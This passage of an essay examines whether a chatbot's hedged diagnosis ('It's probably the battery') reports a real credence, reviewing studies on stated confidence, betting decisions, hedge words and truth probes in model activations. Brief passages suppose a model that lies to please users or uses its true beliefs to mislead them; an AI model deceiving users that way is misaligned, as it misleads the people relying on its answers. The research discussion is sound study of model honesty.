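It would be different if she changed her answer without a reason and without anyone pressing her. Suppose she says that Surat is in India, listens to a hundred sentences about invented towns, and then sincerely denies it. Her friends would first suspect that she had misunderstood the question. If she had understood it, and unrelated sentences regularly had this effect on her, they would stop reporting that she believed Surat was in India. They would also stop if merely hearing her own answer repeated made her abandon it, or if she judged the same argument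 differently each time she heard it. Someone who heard her only once could easily report a belief she never had.

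## Experiments that compare hedges with confidence and choices

Repeating a question tests whether a model's answer is stable, but a stable answer need not affect anything else the model does. A chatbot could output "It's probably the battery" every time the user asks and still recommend the same checks and repairs as one that output "It's probably the starter." R1 is informative only if "probably" varies with some state that also guides the chatbot's choices. Researchers look for such a state by measuring a model's confidence and comparing it with the model's words and decisions.

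### Three measures of confidence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street sort the usual measures into three groups. Researchers can ask a model to state a probability, ask it the same question many times and count how many answers agree, or read off the probability it gives to an answer word such as "Yes". The results can differ widely for a single answer, as in this invented case:

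| Measure | Question to the chatbot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | "How likely is it that the battery is at fault?" | 75% |
| Agreement among samples | "What is wrong with the car?", asked 100 times | 92 answers name the battery |
| Probability of an answer word | "Is it the battery?" | 0.48 for "Yes" |

The chatbot could produce these figures without being confused. If it always named the most likely fault, it would name the battery 100 times in 100, even with a credence of only 0.6. The probability of "Yes" may be low because some of the probability goes to other words. Suppose "Yes" has 0.48, "Probably" has 0.27, "No" has 0.20 and unrelated words have the remaining 0.05. If a researcher counts only "Yes" and "No", as in the measure from Hofweber and colleagues, the result for "Yes" is 0.71 (0.48 ÷ 0.68). With a threshold of one half for "probably", R1 would be true on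 this figure and false on the raw probability of "Yes".

The count of answers also depends on settings that have nothing to do with the car. One is temperature, a number T that the software uses when it converts the model's raw score x for each token into a probability:

pₖ = exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the chatbot names the battery with a probability of 0.6, the starter with 0.3 and the fuse with 0.1. The battery's probability rises to 0.78 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.47 at a temperature of 2. Top-p sampling restricts the draw to the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. If p is 0.5, that set contains only "battery", so every answer names it.

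### Three questions about credences

Keeling and Street ask whether scientists who attribute credences to models mean it literally, whether models have credences, and whether these measures would detect them. They answer yes to the first question. They reject the reading that scientists are only describing next-word probabilities, because scientists also attribute confidence in claims about films, medicine and much else. They also reject the reading that scientists only want useful numbers, regardless of how the model produces them, because many scientists say they want models to be honest about their own confidence, and some warn that a model could produce accurate probabilities by imitating a well-calibrated person. That warning makes sense only if a model's own confidence is separate from the numbers it outputs.

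On the second question, Keeling and Street find the evidence inconclusive. They take a credence to be a real mental state that, together with what an agent values, causes its behaviour. Economists often use the word more thinly, for a number that an observer works out from an agent's choices. Credences in Keeling and Street's sense might explain how a model can move around a simulated space by text commands and then describe it, but so might statistical patterns in language. Models' internal states also carry information about which statements are true, but they point out that this doesn't settle the question, because a desire that happened to correlate with the truth would carry the same information.

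Their answer to the third question is the most damaging for R1. Chance affects every stated probability, so a single report may differ from the model's credence, even if it has one. Repeating the question helps, and sampling at temperature 1 without restricting which tokens can be drawn at least preserves the probabilities the model learned. But nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should match its confidence. Using the probabilities of answer words raises another problem, because a word like "probably" itself expresses a degree of confidence. If a model gives 0.70 to "Yes" and 0.12 to "probably", there is no obvious way to combine the 0.12 with the confidence that "probably" expresses. These figures also change when the researcher rewords the question without changing its meaning.

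### Choices that contradict stated confidence

If a measure of a model's credence works, it should help predict what the model does. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) tested this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked each model about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, measured its confidence, and then gave it $100 to bet at the odds implied by the site's forecasts.

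The right bet depends on the odds as well as on confidence. Suppose a ticket that pays £1 if the battery is at fault costs 70p, and a ticket that pays £1 if it isn't costs 30p. For a chatbot with a credence of 0.6 that the battery is at fault, the first ticket is worth 60p on average and the second is worth 40p, so it should buy the second. It would then be betting against the battery being at fault even though R1 was true of it. Pal and colleagues allow for this by working out which side each model should bet on, given its confidence and the odds. No model bet on that side more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side in most cases.

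Most of the models had handled a practice bet on a coin toss well, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the result. Their bets were also similar, with a correlation of about 90%, whether they were told to maximise expected money or a more cautious measure of value. The bets seem to have been guided by something fairly steady, which was not the confidence the researchers had measured.

Two other tests gave milder results. When the models could look up answers to trivia questions, they generally searched more often if their confidence was low, but the relationship was only moderate, and close to zero for some models. When a user told them an answer was wrong, they were somewhat more likely to keep it if they had been confident about it. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the claims it gives a probability of 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. Good calibration hardly predicted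 consistency in the three tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro was well calibrated but sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap in decisions about whether to answer. Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses four. A model should answer only if its confidence is above 0.8. At 0.6, for example, it would lose a point on average (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 4). The models' stated confidence was often a useful guide to their accuracy, but they kept answering when penalties were high, and lost heavily.

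### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, cite the betting result as one reason to doubt that models have coherent beliefs. But they argue that people are inconsistent in similar ways, because people translate vague beliefs into numbers or choices imperfectly. They therefore ask whether one hidden quantity can explain most of what a model says and does about a case, allowing for some noise in each answer.

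The nine models range from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, to GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model was given 500 cases in each of three settings. In the medical setting, it read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript from Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and judged one of the players. In the third, it read the materials for a social science experiment and predicted which of two groups would have the higher average result.

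For each case, the model answered 16 prompts in separate queries. Three asked for a likelihood, one as a number, one as a range of probabilities, and one as a phrase from a list running from "Very unlikely" to "Very likely". The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these gave no further guidance, and the remaining 12 presented four decision problems in three ways each. For example, the model might read that it should screen the patient if the probability of disease was at least 20%, that missing a case was four times as bad as a false alarm, or that a bet on disease would win four points or lose one. These three versions are equivalent for an agent that cares only about the average outcome. If a bet wins r points or loses one, such an agent should accept the bet whenever the probability of winning is above 1/(r + 1).

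Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model with a single number z between 0 and 1 for each case, which they interpret as the language model's degree of belief. The probability that it states should fall around z, with some scatter. For a yes-or-no decision, the chance of a yes depends on z like this:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β × logit(z), where logit(z) = ln(z / (1 − z)) and β > 0

Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief makes a yes more likely. The model is equally likely to choose yes or no when logit(z) = −α/β, and a larger β makes its choices change more sharply around that point. If that point is z = 0.2 and β is 3, the model says yes 8% of the time when z is 0.1 and 83% of the time when z is 0.3. With a much larger β, it would almost always say no below 0.2 and yes above it.

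To test the fit, they took new cases, estimated z from a model's three likelihood answers, and predicted its 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. They scored the predictions with a form of AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen case where the model's answer was yes gets a higher prediction than one where it was no, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For example, if the predictions were 0.9 and 0.6 for two yes cases, and 0.7 and 0.2 for two no cases, three of the four possible pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would be 0.75.

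Smolin and Wilder summarise the result for the most capable models as AUCs above 0.90, though their detailed results for highly capable models range from about 0.8 to 0.95 across the three settings. The predictions also held up for ways of presenting a decision, and for whole settings, that were not used in the fitting. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference. These scores measure how well z predicts the model's own choices, so a model could score 0.95 and still be wrong about most of the patients.

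A single stated probability measured z well. For the best models, its predictive success above chance was over 90% of that achieved using all the other answers. Chance is an AUC of 0.5, so if all the other answers gave an AUC of 0.92 and the stated probability alone gave 0.88, for example, the share would be 0.38 ÷ 0.42, or about 90%.

The weaker models also made these choices more often as z rose, but the relationship was loose, and their stated probabilities were poorer measurements. Their choices also depended on how a decision was presented. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models can still have degrees of belief, but may not hold them as probabilities that they then compare with a threshold. If such a model says "It's probably the battery", that might reliably show that the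 model favours the battery more than in other cases, without showing that its credence is above one half.

### Why the betting results look different

The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions suggest. The models whose bets contradicted their confidence date from 2024 and 2025. Smolin and Wilder also found poor consistency in weaker models, and their favourable result depends mainly on the strongest ones.

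The studies also apply different standards. Pal and colleagues take the measured confidence as given and work out what the model should do with it. In their main analysis, Smolin and Wilder estimate from the data how much belief a model needs before it says yes to each prompt. If a model accepted a bet only at a credence of 0.5 or higher when the odds justified accepting it at 0.2, it would often choose wrongly by the first standard but be quite predictable by the second. Smolin and Wilder also compared the fitted thresholds with the instructed ones, and GPT-5.6 Terra again came closest to following the instructions.

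The bettors also saw the market odds only when they bet, not when they were asked the question that measured their confidence. The odds are evidence about what other forecasters think, so taking them into account could reasonably bring a model's credence closer to them, but it wouldn't justify a bet on the opposite side. The 16 prompts avoid this complication because they all repeat the same case and ask the model to reason before it answers.

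*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test that needs no assumption about what a model values. If a stated probability reflects all the model's relevant information, the model's decisions shouldn't provide any more information about the truth. Suppose a chatbot gives a 60% probability of a bad battery for each of 100 cars, and 60 of them do have bad batteries, so its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. It recommends a new battery for 50 of the cars, and 35 of those need one, compared with 25 of the other 50. The chatbot therefore had information about which cars had bad batteries that its stated probabilities left out.

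Yamin and colleagues found discrepancies of this kind in simplified medical diagnosis tasks, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. Wilder co-wrote both this paper and the study with 16 prompts, so the two favourable results don't come from independent groups.

### A reply to Keeling and Street, and its limits

These experiments suggest a reply to the doubts about measurement. Keeling and Street look for a principle that would convert one kind of output into a credence, and show that each candidate fails. Smolin and Wilder instead treat each answer as a noisy measurement of the belief and check it against the others. Random variation in a single answer is then not an obstacle, as long as the variation is small. They also sampled at a temperature of 1, the setting that Keeling and Street regard as least arbitrary.

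This approach also doesn't require researchers to decide in advance how much a phrase such as "Somewhat likely" should count, because the fitting estimates how the phrase relates to the model's other answers. But a chatbot may use "probably" less carefully in ordinary conversation than when it picks a phrase from a list.

The reply doesn't answer Keeling and Street's question of whether credences exist. They take a credence to be a real state that causes behaviour, whereas z is a number that observers fit to outputs. A simple kidney-risk calculator could compute one score from a patient's age and medical history, print it as a probability, and compare it with each threshold. Its answers would fit the statistical model almost perfectly, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient.

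In an essay on whether language models have beliefs, Wilder agrees that predictability isn't enough and, like Dennett, thinks the behaviour must also make sense as that of a fairly rational agent. The calculator meets this standard within its one task, so an interpretationist who wants to exclude it has to point to how narrow its behaviour is. A language model showed the same kind of order in three very different settings, so the comparison with a calculator is less apt. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

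Their data also bear on whose belief R1 would report. They had DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemma 3 12B reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed one piece of reasoning still helped to predict decisions that followed another, though usually less well. The weights therefore account for part of the belief, and much of the rest depends on what happens in a particular conversation.

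*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) further supports reporting beliefs as those of a single thread. Probabilities gathered from a model in different conversations frequently broke basic rules, such as that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1. Stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. A chatbot might give the battery 0.6, the starter 0.4 and the fuse 0.2 in three separate threads, which adds up to 1.2, but give probabilities that add up to 1 if the user asked about all three in one thread. However, it could have kept the total at 1 simply because its earlier answers were in the context window.

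### What models mean by uncertainty words

People who hear R1 will interpret "probably" as they would if a person had said it. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, including "unlikely", "possible", "probable" and "almost certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

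On average, the models ordered the expressions as people do but tended to give them higher numbers. The gap was largest for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. People also disagree with each other about this word, with some placing it near zero and others near 50. A listener could therefore be misled even if a model's estimate is good. Petridis and colleagues point out that if a chatbot outputs "Side effects are unlikely", a patient may take the risk to be lower than the number the model gives for "unlikely".

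Asking the models to explain their answers usually made each one more consistent with itself but increased the differences between models. A few explanations were badly wrong. GPT-5.4-nano once gave "impossible" a probability of 90%, and GPT-OSS-20B sometimes estimated how likely anyone was to type the prompt instead of interpreting the expression in it. Petridis and colleagues used one fixed English template for each kind of question, so the upward shift might partly depend on that wording and might not carry over to other languages. They also cite earlier work by Belem and colleagues, in which models gave the same expression a higher number when it accompanied a statement that the models treated as true.

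In a further test, a model received a number, chose a word for it, and then turned that word back into a number in a separate query. GPT-5.5 missed the original number by an average of 4.5 points, Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, and Mistral-7B by 27, which is worse than the 25-point average from answering 50 every time. A reporter could put some trust in the first two models' choice of words for a given number. But the test supplies the number, so it doesn't show that a model's "probably" about a car is based on an internal number.

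### Hedges and accuracy

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, studied hedges that models attached to their own answers. They built a table of the numbers that people associate with 115 expressions, and prompted models to include such expressions while answering questions in science, medicine and mathematics. They checked whether the numbers people gave for these expressions could be used to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. With GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the numbers separated the two better than chance in seven of eight tests. The exception was GPT-4o on a set of school mathematics problems, where its more confident wording tended to go with wrong answers.

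They also worked out which numbers would best predict whether each model's answers were correct. For GPT-4o on one set of science questions, some of the results were very different from the human values:

| Expression | People's average | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

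Duan and colleagues describe the right-hand column as the confidence that GPT-4o expresses with each phrase, but it reflects how often the model's diagnoses are correct when it uses that phrase. A mechanic who is right about a third of the time when she says "very likely" is overconfident, but she doesn't necessarily use the phrase to mean one chance in three. The more extreme values may also rest on few answers, since the authors acknowledge that rare expressions are hard to estimate. GPT-4o is an old model, too. The table is better evidence of how far to trust its diagnoses than of what it believed when it gave them.

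A model's confidence can also reflect its beliefs without being accurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports that every model tested was overconfident about its chances of completing a task, although most could tell better than chance which tasks they would complete. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), four models answered a question, reported their confidence, and then decided whether to commit to the answer or withhold it from the user. Their confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted whether they were right. That would make "probably" a poor reason to buy a battery, but R1 requires this kind of connection between confidence and choice, because it is about the chatbot's opinion and not about the car.

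This is compatible with the finding that models kept answering when wrong answers carried heavy penalties. A model could withhold the answers it was least confident about and still not withhold more of them when the penalty rose.

### Hedging as a trained habit

Training can change a model's hedges without changing whatever guides its decisions. Yamin and colleagues point out that fine-tuning or training on people's preferences could lead a model to state distorted probabilities. Some developers train models to express uncertainty as people do, partly to increase users' trust. Duan and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 in which models' wording was often more or less decisive than their underlying probabilities warranted.

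Suppose developers reward a modest tone, and the chatbot learns to put "probably" in every diagnosis. It tells 100 drivers, "It's probably the battery." Its credence is 0.95 in 40 of these cases, 0.6 in another 40 and 0.3 in the remaining 20. R1 is true in the first 80 cases and false in the last 20, but a neighbour can't tell from the wording which kind of case she is hearing about. She would also be wrong to infer real doubt in the first 40. If the chatbot had instead written "It's the battery" in the first 40 cases and "It might be the battery" in the last 20, she could have inferred from "probably" that its credence was about 0.6.

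## Evidence from inside the model

If a chatbot puts "probably" in every diagnosis, the word doesn't show whether the chatbot is nearly certain or only guessing. Researchers can look instead at its activations, the numbers that the network computes while it processes a particular text. Activations also matter to representationalists, who think that a belief needs an inner representation with the right causal role.

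R1 could then be false of a chatbot that always named the battery and never contradicted itself. Its network might have learned only that "battery" often follows messages about cars that won't start, with nothing in it that represents the condition of this car. R1 would also be true of a chatbot that was instructed to blame the starter and output "It's the starter", if an internal state that represented the battery as the likely fault guided which tests it ran.

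### Whether language models represent anything

In the 2026 version of *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assess language models against several theories of representation. Informational theories require an internal state to carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire. The main example is Othello-GPT, a model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without describing the board or the rules. They trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

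The model might still not use this information. A sufficiently powerful probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and compute the board from a list of moves encoded in the activations. Fodor required a representation to have causal powers, and researchers tested for these by editing Othello-GPT's activations to encode a different board. The model's predicted moves changed, sometimes to moves that were illegal on the real board. The same method works for grammar. After "I ate these", a model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple", and editing its representation of "these" from plural to singular should reverse that order.

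Fodor also required representations to interact roughly as beliefs do in ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite work on Claude 3.5 Haiku that traced how the model combined separately stored facts to reach an answer. They also cite a network trained on clock arithmetic that first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones, then developed a general method and dropped the memorised answers. Other results fit Fodor's requirement less well. Othello-GPT may choose its moves using many separate, narrow rules, and some models that learn "A is B" fail to infer "B is A".

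According to structural theories, representations are like maps, whose parts are related to each other in the same way as the places they depict. When researchers showed GPT-3 the numerical codes for some reds, it could predict the codes for blues, which suggests that its states for colours are related to each other in roughly the way the colours are. According to teleosemantic theories, what a state represents depends on what it was selected for. A toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving things because toads with such states caught more flies. Training selects weights that reduce prediction errors, and representing the world may be a way to reduce them. Goldstein and Levinstein don't think it matters that the adjustments in training, unlike mutations, aren't random.

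A chatbot has no direct contact with the user's car. Goldstein and Levinstein answer the general worry about lack of direct contact by pointing out that causal chains can be long. Cats cause text about cats, and that text shapes a model's states. In the battery case the chain is short, since the car failed to start and the user typed a message about it. So nothing obvious prevents a chatbot from having a state that represents this battery, although the findings on board squares and colours don't show that any chatbot has one.

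Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious about whether models have dispositions to act. Coding agents break a task into parts, test their work and revise their plans, and it is natural to describe this in terms of beliefs and desires. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and current agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. Goldstein and Levinstein regard the instability of models' answers as potentially the most serious threat. Besides the reply that each conversation contains a different agent, they suggest that the model may have a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its beliefs stay the same while its statements vary. If that is right, a chatbot that switched to the starter when the user complained was lying, and R1 remained true. They leave the question open but expect representationalists to settle it more easily than interpretationists,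 because researchers can inspect every internal state of a model.

### How a truth probe works, and how early ones failed

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, by Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a typical way to build and test a truth probe, a classifier like the one that Dies and colleagues used to measure stability:

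1. The researchers collect yes/no questions with known answers, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" They balance the set so that "yes" is right as often as "no". Otherwise a probe could score well by detecting the word "yes".
2. They give the model each question with "Yes" as the answer and again with "No", and label each pair as factual or not.
3. They record the activations at each layer, or stage of processing, while the model takes in the answer word.
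4. They fit the probe to 90% of the data. It learns a weight for each activation and a constant b, chosen so that its output is high for factual answers and low for the rest.
5. They test it on the remaining 10%, and then in settings unlike the ones it learned from.

The probe's output is:

P(factual) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of each activation times its weight. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two. If w is (1.5, −0.5) and b is −0.5, activations of (2, 1) give w·h + b = 2 and an output of 0.88, while activations of (0, 1) give −1 and 0.27. The weights define a "truth direction", and the further the activations lie along it, the higher the output. The probe doesn't change the language model, and it receives only the activations, not the words.

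In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) found a weakness in an early probing method that Azaria and Mitchell published in 2023. The method's data included sentences such as "Penguins can fly" but no negations such as "Penguins cannot fly". Adding negations to a set of common facts cut the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

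Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation, which Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, summarise. Models represent truth along two directions instead of one. A general direction separates true statements from false ones, and another does so too but reverses when the statement is negated. A probe that has seen only affirmative sentences can't tell these directions apart and may rely on both. In simplified numbers:

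| Statement | General direction | Reversing direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France (true) | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Penguins can fly (false) | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Penguins cannot fly (true) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France (false) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The sum separates the affirmative statements perfectly but fails to separate the negated ones. Applied to the car, such a probe could give a confident reading for "It's the battery" and a worthless one for "It isn't the battery". Probes have improved since then. Adarsh and colleagues report that work from 2025 found more consistent truth directions in more capable models.

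### Four standards for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein looked inside models partly because the usual ways of eliciting beliefs depend on rewards. For example, a forecaster might give a probability of x and receive 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. With a credence of 0.6, she can expect 76 cents if she reports 0.6 but only 67 cents if she reports 0.9, so she has a financial reason to report her real credence. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though this is harder to maintain now that models run long software projects. They propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

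Accuracy requires the probe's readings to be right on questions the model can be expected to answer correctly. Nobody yet knows what is wrong with the user's car, so researchers would have to test the probe on settled claims such as "A flat battery can stop a car from starting". But settled claims that are true also tend to be widely believed or easy to check online. A probe that detected common advice instead of truth would pass the test, and would then give "It's the battery" a high reading for almost any car that wouldn't start.

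Researchers can check coherence without looking inside the model. If the chatbot's credence that the battery is the problem is 0.6, as before, "It isn't the battery" and "It's the starter or the fuse" should both get 0.4. Rewording the diagnosis as "The battery is the cause" should leave it at 0.6. But coherence alone doesn't identify the model's beliefs, because what most people believe is also roughly coherent. Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method from Burns and colleagues that searched for consistent states, and found it fragile.

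The car example depends heavily on uniformity, the requirement that one way of reading the activations work for every subject. We have no list of established facts about this particular breakdown to train a probe on, so a probe trained on cities and medicines has to work on the car too. Herrmann and Levinstein treat uniformity partly as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, and it would then have beliefs in some sense, but nobody would know where to look for the one about the car.

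Finally, the model has to use the state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers pushed its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it might recommend a newspaper instead. They could also push the state for "It's the battery" towards false and see whether the chatbot stopped suggesting a battery test and began pricing starters. If its answer only lost the word "battery", the state might control only wording. The expected result also depends on the chatbot's aims, since one that aimed to mislead the user would use its true beliefs to choose a false answer.

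In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) apply all four standards. They use linear probes with controls on the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, which move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy. They also did well on use, because steering (shifting the activations along a probe's direction) reliably changed what the models did afterwards. The truth directions were consistent across subjects when the probes' training data were diverse. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard find the results for single heads particularly encouraging, and conclude that models can have attitudes such as belief on some standard accounts, including minimal functionalism, which identifies mental states by the roles they play.

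This is much better evidence than the early probes provided, and it weakens the claim that nothing in a language model resembles belief. But the moderate coherence is a problem for R1 in particular. A reading of 0.6 for "It's the battery" supports R1 only if "It isn't the battery" gets close to 0.4. If both got 0.6, the same method would also support the report that the model thinks it probably isn't the battery.

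### Whether the readings survive a change of context

Lampinen and colleagues tested probes over the course of a conversation, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from 2025. They first told the model that today was "opposite day" and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. The probe's readings also reversed, scoring false answers as factual. The probe may have been detecting which answer was appropriate, so the researchers added correctly labelled opposite-day examples to its training to obtain a truth direction that didn't depend on appropriateness.

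They then replayed a published conversation in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, and measured the gap between right and wrong answers:

margin = sum over the questions of (score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer)

A question adds 3 to the margin if the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one scores −1, and adds −3 if those scores are swapped. The margin stayed about the same for basic science questions. For questions on the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (felt experiences), it became negative, even with the improved probe. The same thing happened in a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras. When the script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the readings shifted back and forth as Gemma took each side.

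Lampinen and colleagues think that role-play explains this better than changes of belief. Stories that were plainly science fiction had much less effect, while replaying another model's conversation had about as much effect as a conversation in which Gemma wrote its own replies. The researchers tested few conversations, though, and took their readings after the answer word, so they couldn't confirm that these states caused the answers. The effect was somewhat weaker in the smaller 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and slight in the 4-billion one.

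Suppose the user tells the chatbot to answer as a garage owner who blames the starter for everything, and the probe's reading for "It's the battery" drops. The probe may now be picking up what the garage owner treats as true, so the drop wouldn't show that R1 had become false of the Assistant. Beckmann and Butlin's evidence that models playing Charles Darwin keep most of their representations of truth fits the stability of the science questions. But a diagnosis that came up in the conversation is more like the questions that flipped.

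Adarsh and colleagues measured the effect of added text more directly, in four models with 3 billion to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. This gave one direction for truth with the passage and one without, and they calculated the angle between the two. An angle of zero would mean that the passage had not changed the direction, and 90 degrees would mean that the two directions had nothing in common. The angle was near 90 degrees in early layers, fell sharply in the middle ones, and never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training produced larger angles than passages that agreed with it.

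The instructions told the model which side to take, so the differences may partly reflect preparation to support or refute a statement, whatever the model's own view. *How Context Shapes Truth* also cites a more encouraging result from Bao and colleagues, who trained probes on factual statements and found that they also worked on answers to questions about a passage in the prompt. A probe may therefore be able to read information that a model has only from its conversation, such as the chatbot's information about the car. Work in a neighbouring field gives a reason for caution. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) examines how models represent what other people believe, and reports that these representations were brittle when the prompt varied.

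Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish representations stored in a model's weights from those that appear in its activations in response to a prompt. The weights could include a representation about flat batteries in general, but the diagnosis of this car exists only in activations that depend on the user's message. If a probe found the diagnosis in Monday's thread, that would support reporting it as the model's belief in that thread. It would support the same report about a later thread only if that thread included the same information.

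### Reading a hedge

Nearly all this work concerns plain statements, but R1 attributes a hedged thought. A probe's output of 0.6 for "It's the battery" does not necessarily mean that the model's credence is 0.6. Suppose a probe gives 0.6 to each of 100 claims, and 60 of them are true. The model might have been moderately confident of every claim. Or it might have been certain that 60 were true and 40 were false, while the probe failed to distinguish the two groups. The probe is well calibrated in both cases, but its output matches the model's confidence only in the first.

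Some researchers have looked for graded states directly. They use hidden Markov models, which are processes that move between hidden states and produce a visible symbol at each step. An ideal observer of the symbols would keep a probability for each hidden state, and researchers call this set of probabilities a belief state. In the car example, the hidden state is the fault and the belief state is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Shai and colleagues (2024), who trained small networks on such processes and found the belief states laid out geometrically in the activations. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) extends this to ordinary language models that receive the symbols in their context window, and reports that linear probes can decode the belief state from their activations.

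The paper compares its results with what a probe could recover if the model tracked only the probabilities of the next symbol. This control is needed because different credences can lead to the same prediction. With the chances used earlier in the car example, credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the battery, starter and fuse give dim headlights a probability of 0.58, and so do credences of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A model that tracked only the prediction would have no state that distinguished the starter from the fuse.

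Of these results, this one comes closest to finding something inside the model that corresponds to "probably", but the setting is artificial. The probes read activations after at least 15,000 symbols from one process, whereas the user typed a short message. Each sequence also had its own probe, so the result doesn't show that a single probe would work for different subjects. Decoding a belief state also doesn't show that the model uses it as a belief.

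Another approach would be to probe the hedged sentence itself. Its training examples would need labels, and whether "It's probably the battery" is true depends on whose information counts. Researchers could deal with this by putting all the relevant information in the prompt. If a bag holds 60 red balls and 40 blue ones, "The next ball will probably be red" is true, although nothing settles whether the next ball will be red. A probe trained on such cases could then be tried on the car before and after the user reports bright headlights, which should take the credence in the battery from 0.6 to 0.14:

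| Sentence | Reading expected at 0.6 | Reading expected at 0.14 |
|---|---|---|
| It's the battery | Middling | Low |
| It's probably the battery | True | False |
| It might be the battery | True | True |

If the probe still read "It's probably the battery" as true at 0.14, it might be responding to cautious wording. The pattern in the table would instead be good evidence that the chatbot's state distinguished the hedges by strength. Under Yalcin's clause, R1 requires only the right credence in the plain claim, but a representationalist looking for an inner state with the content "probably p" would need the second row as well as the first.

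### Whether behaviour has to come first

Friedman and Duede (2026) object in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that probes are too coarse to distinguish belief from similar states. Their main example is acceptance, which the philosopher Michael Bratman described as treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. A mechanic with a customer in a hurry might act as if the battery were at fault because it is quick to replace, while suspecting the starter. An accepted claim can guide a system's behavior, appear across many topics and fit with other accepted claims, so it could meet much of what the four standards require.

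People distinguish belief from acceptance by changing the situation. A belief responds to evidence but stays the same when only the practical stakes change, whereas acceptance varies with the stakes. Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can capture this difference. They add that researchers tend to find the categories they bring. For example, probes for Othello gave very different results when squares were labelled "black" and "white" than when they were labelled "mine" and "yours". Friedman and Duede use a comparison from neuroscience, that nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather, to argue that research should begin with what models do as their training, prompts, tools and context windows vary. They accept that internal methods are worth pursuing, but as a smaller part of the work.

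The best reply is that researchers can vary the situation and read the activations at the same time. They could double the price of a new battery in one version of the conversation and add the bright headlights in another. If the chatbot believes that the battery is probably the problem, the reading should stay near 0.6 when the price changes and fall when the headlights are added. If it has only accepted the diagnosis, the price should affect the reading. This test needs a truth probe that works in all the versions, but it doesn't need examples labelled "belief" and "acceptance". Herrmann and Levinstein's use standard already ties the inner state to behaviour, since it depends on what the model does after researchers alter that state.

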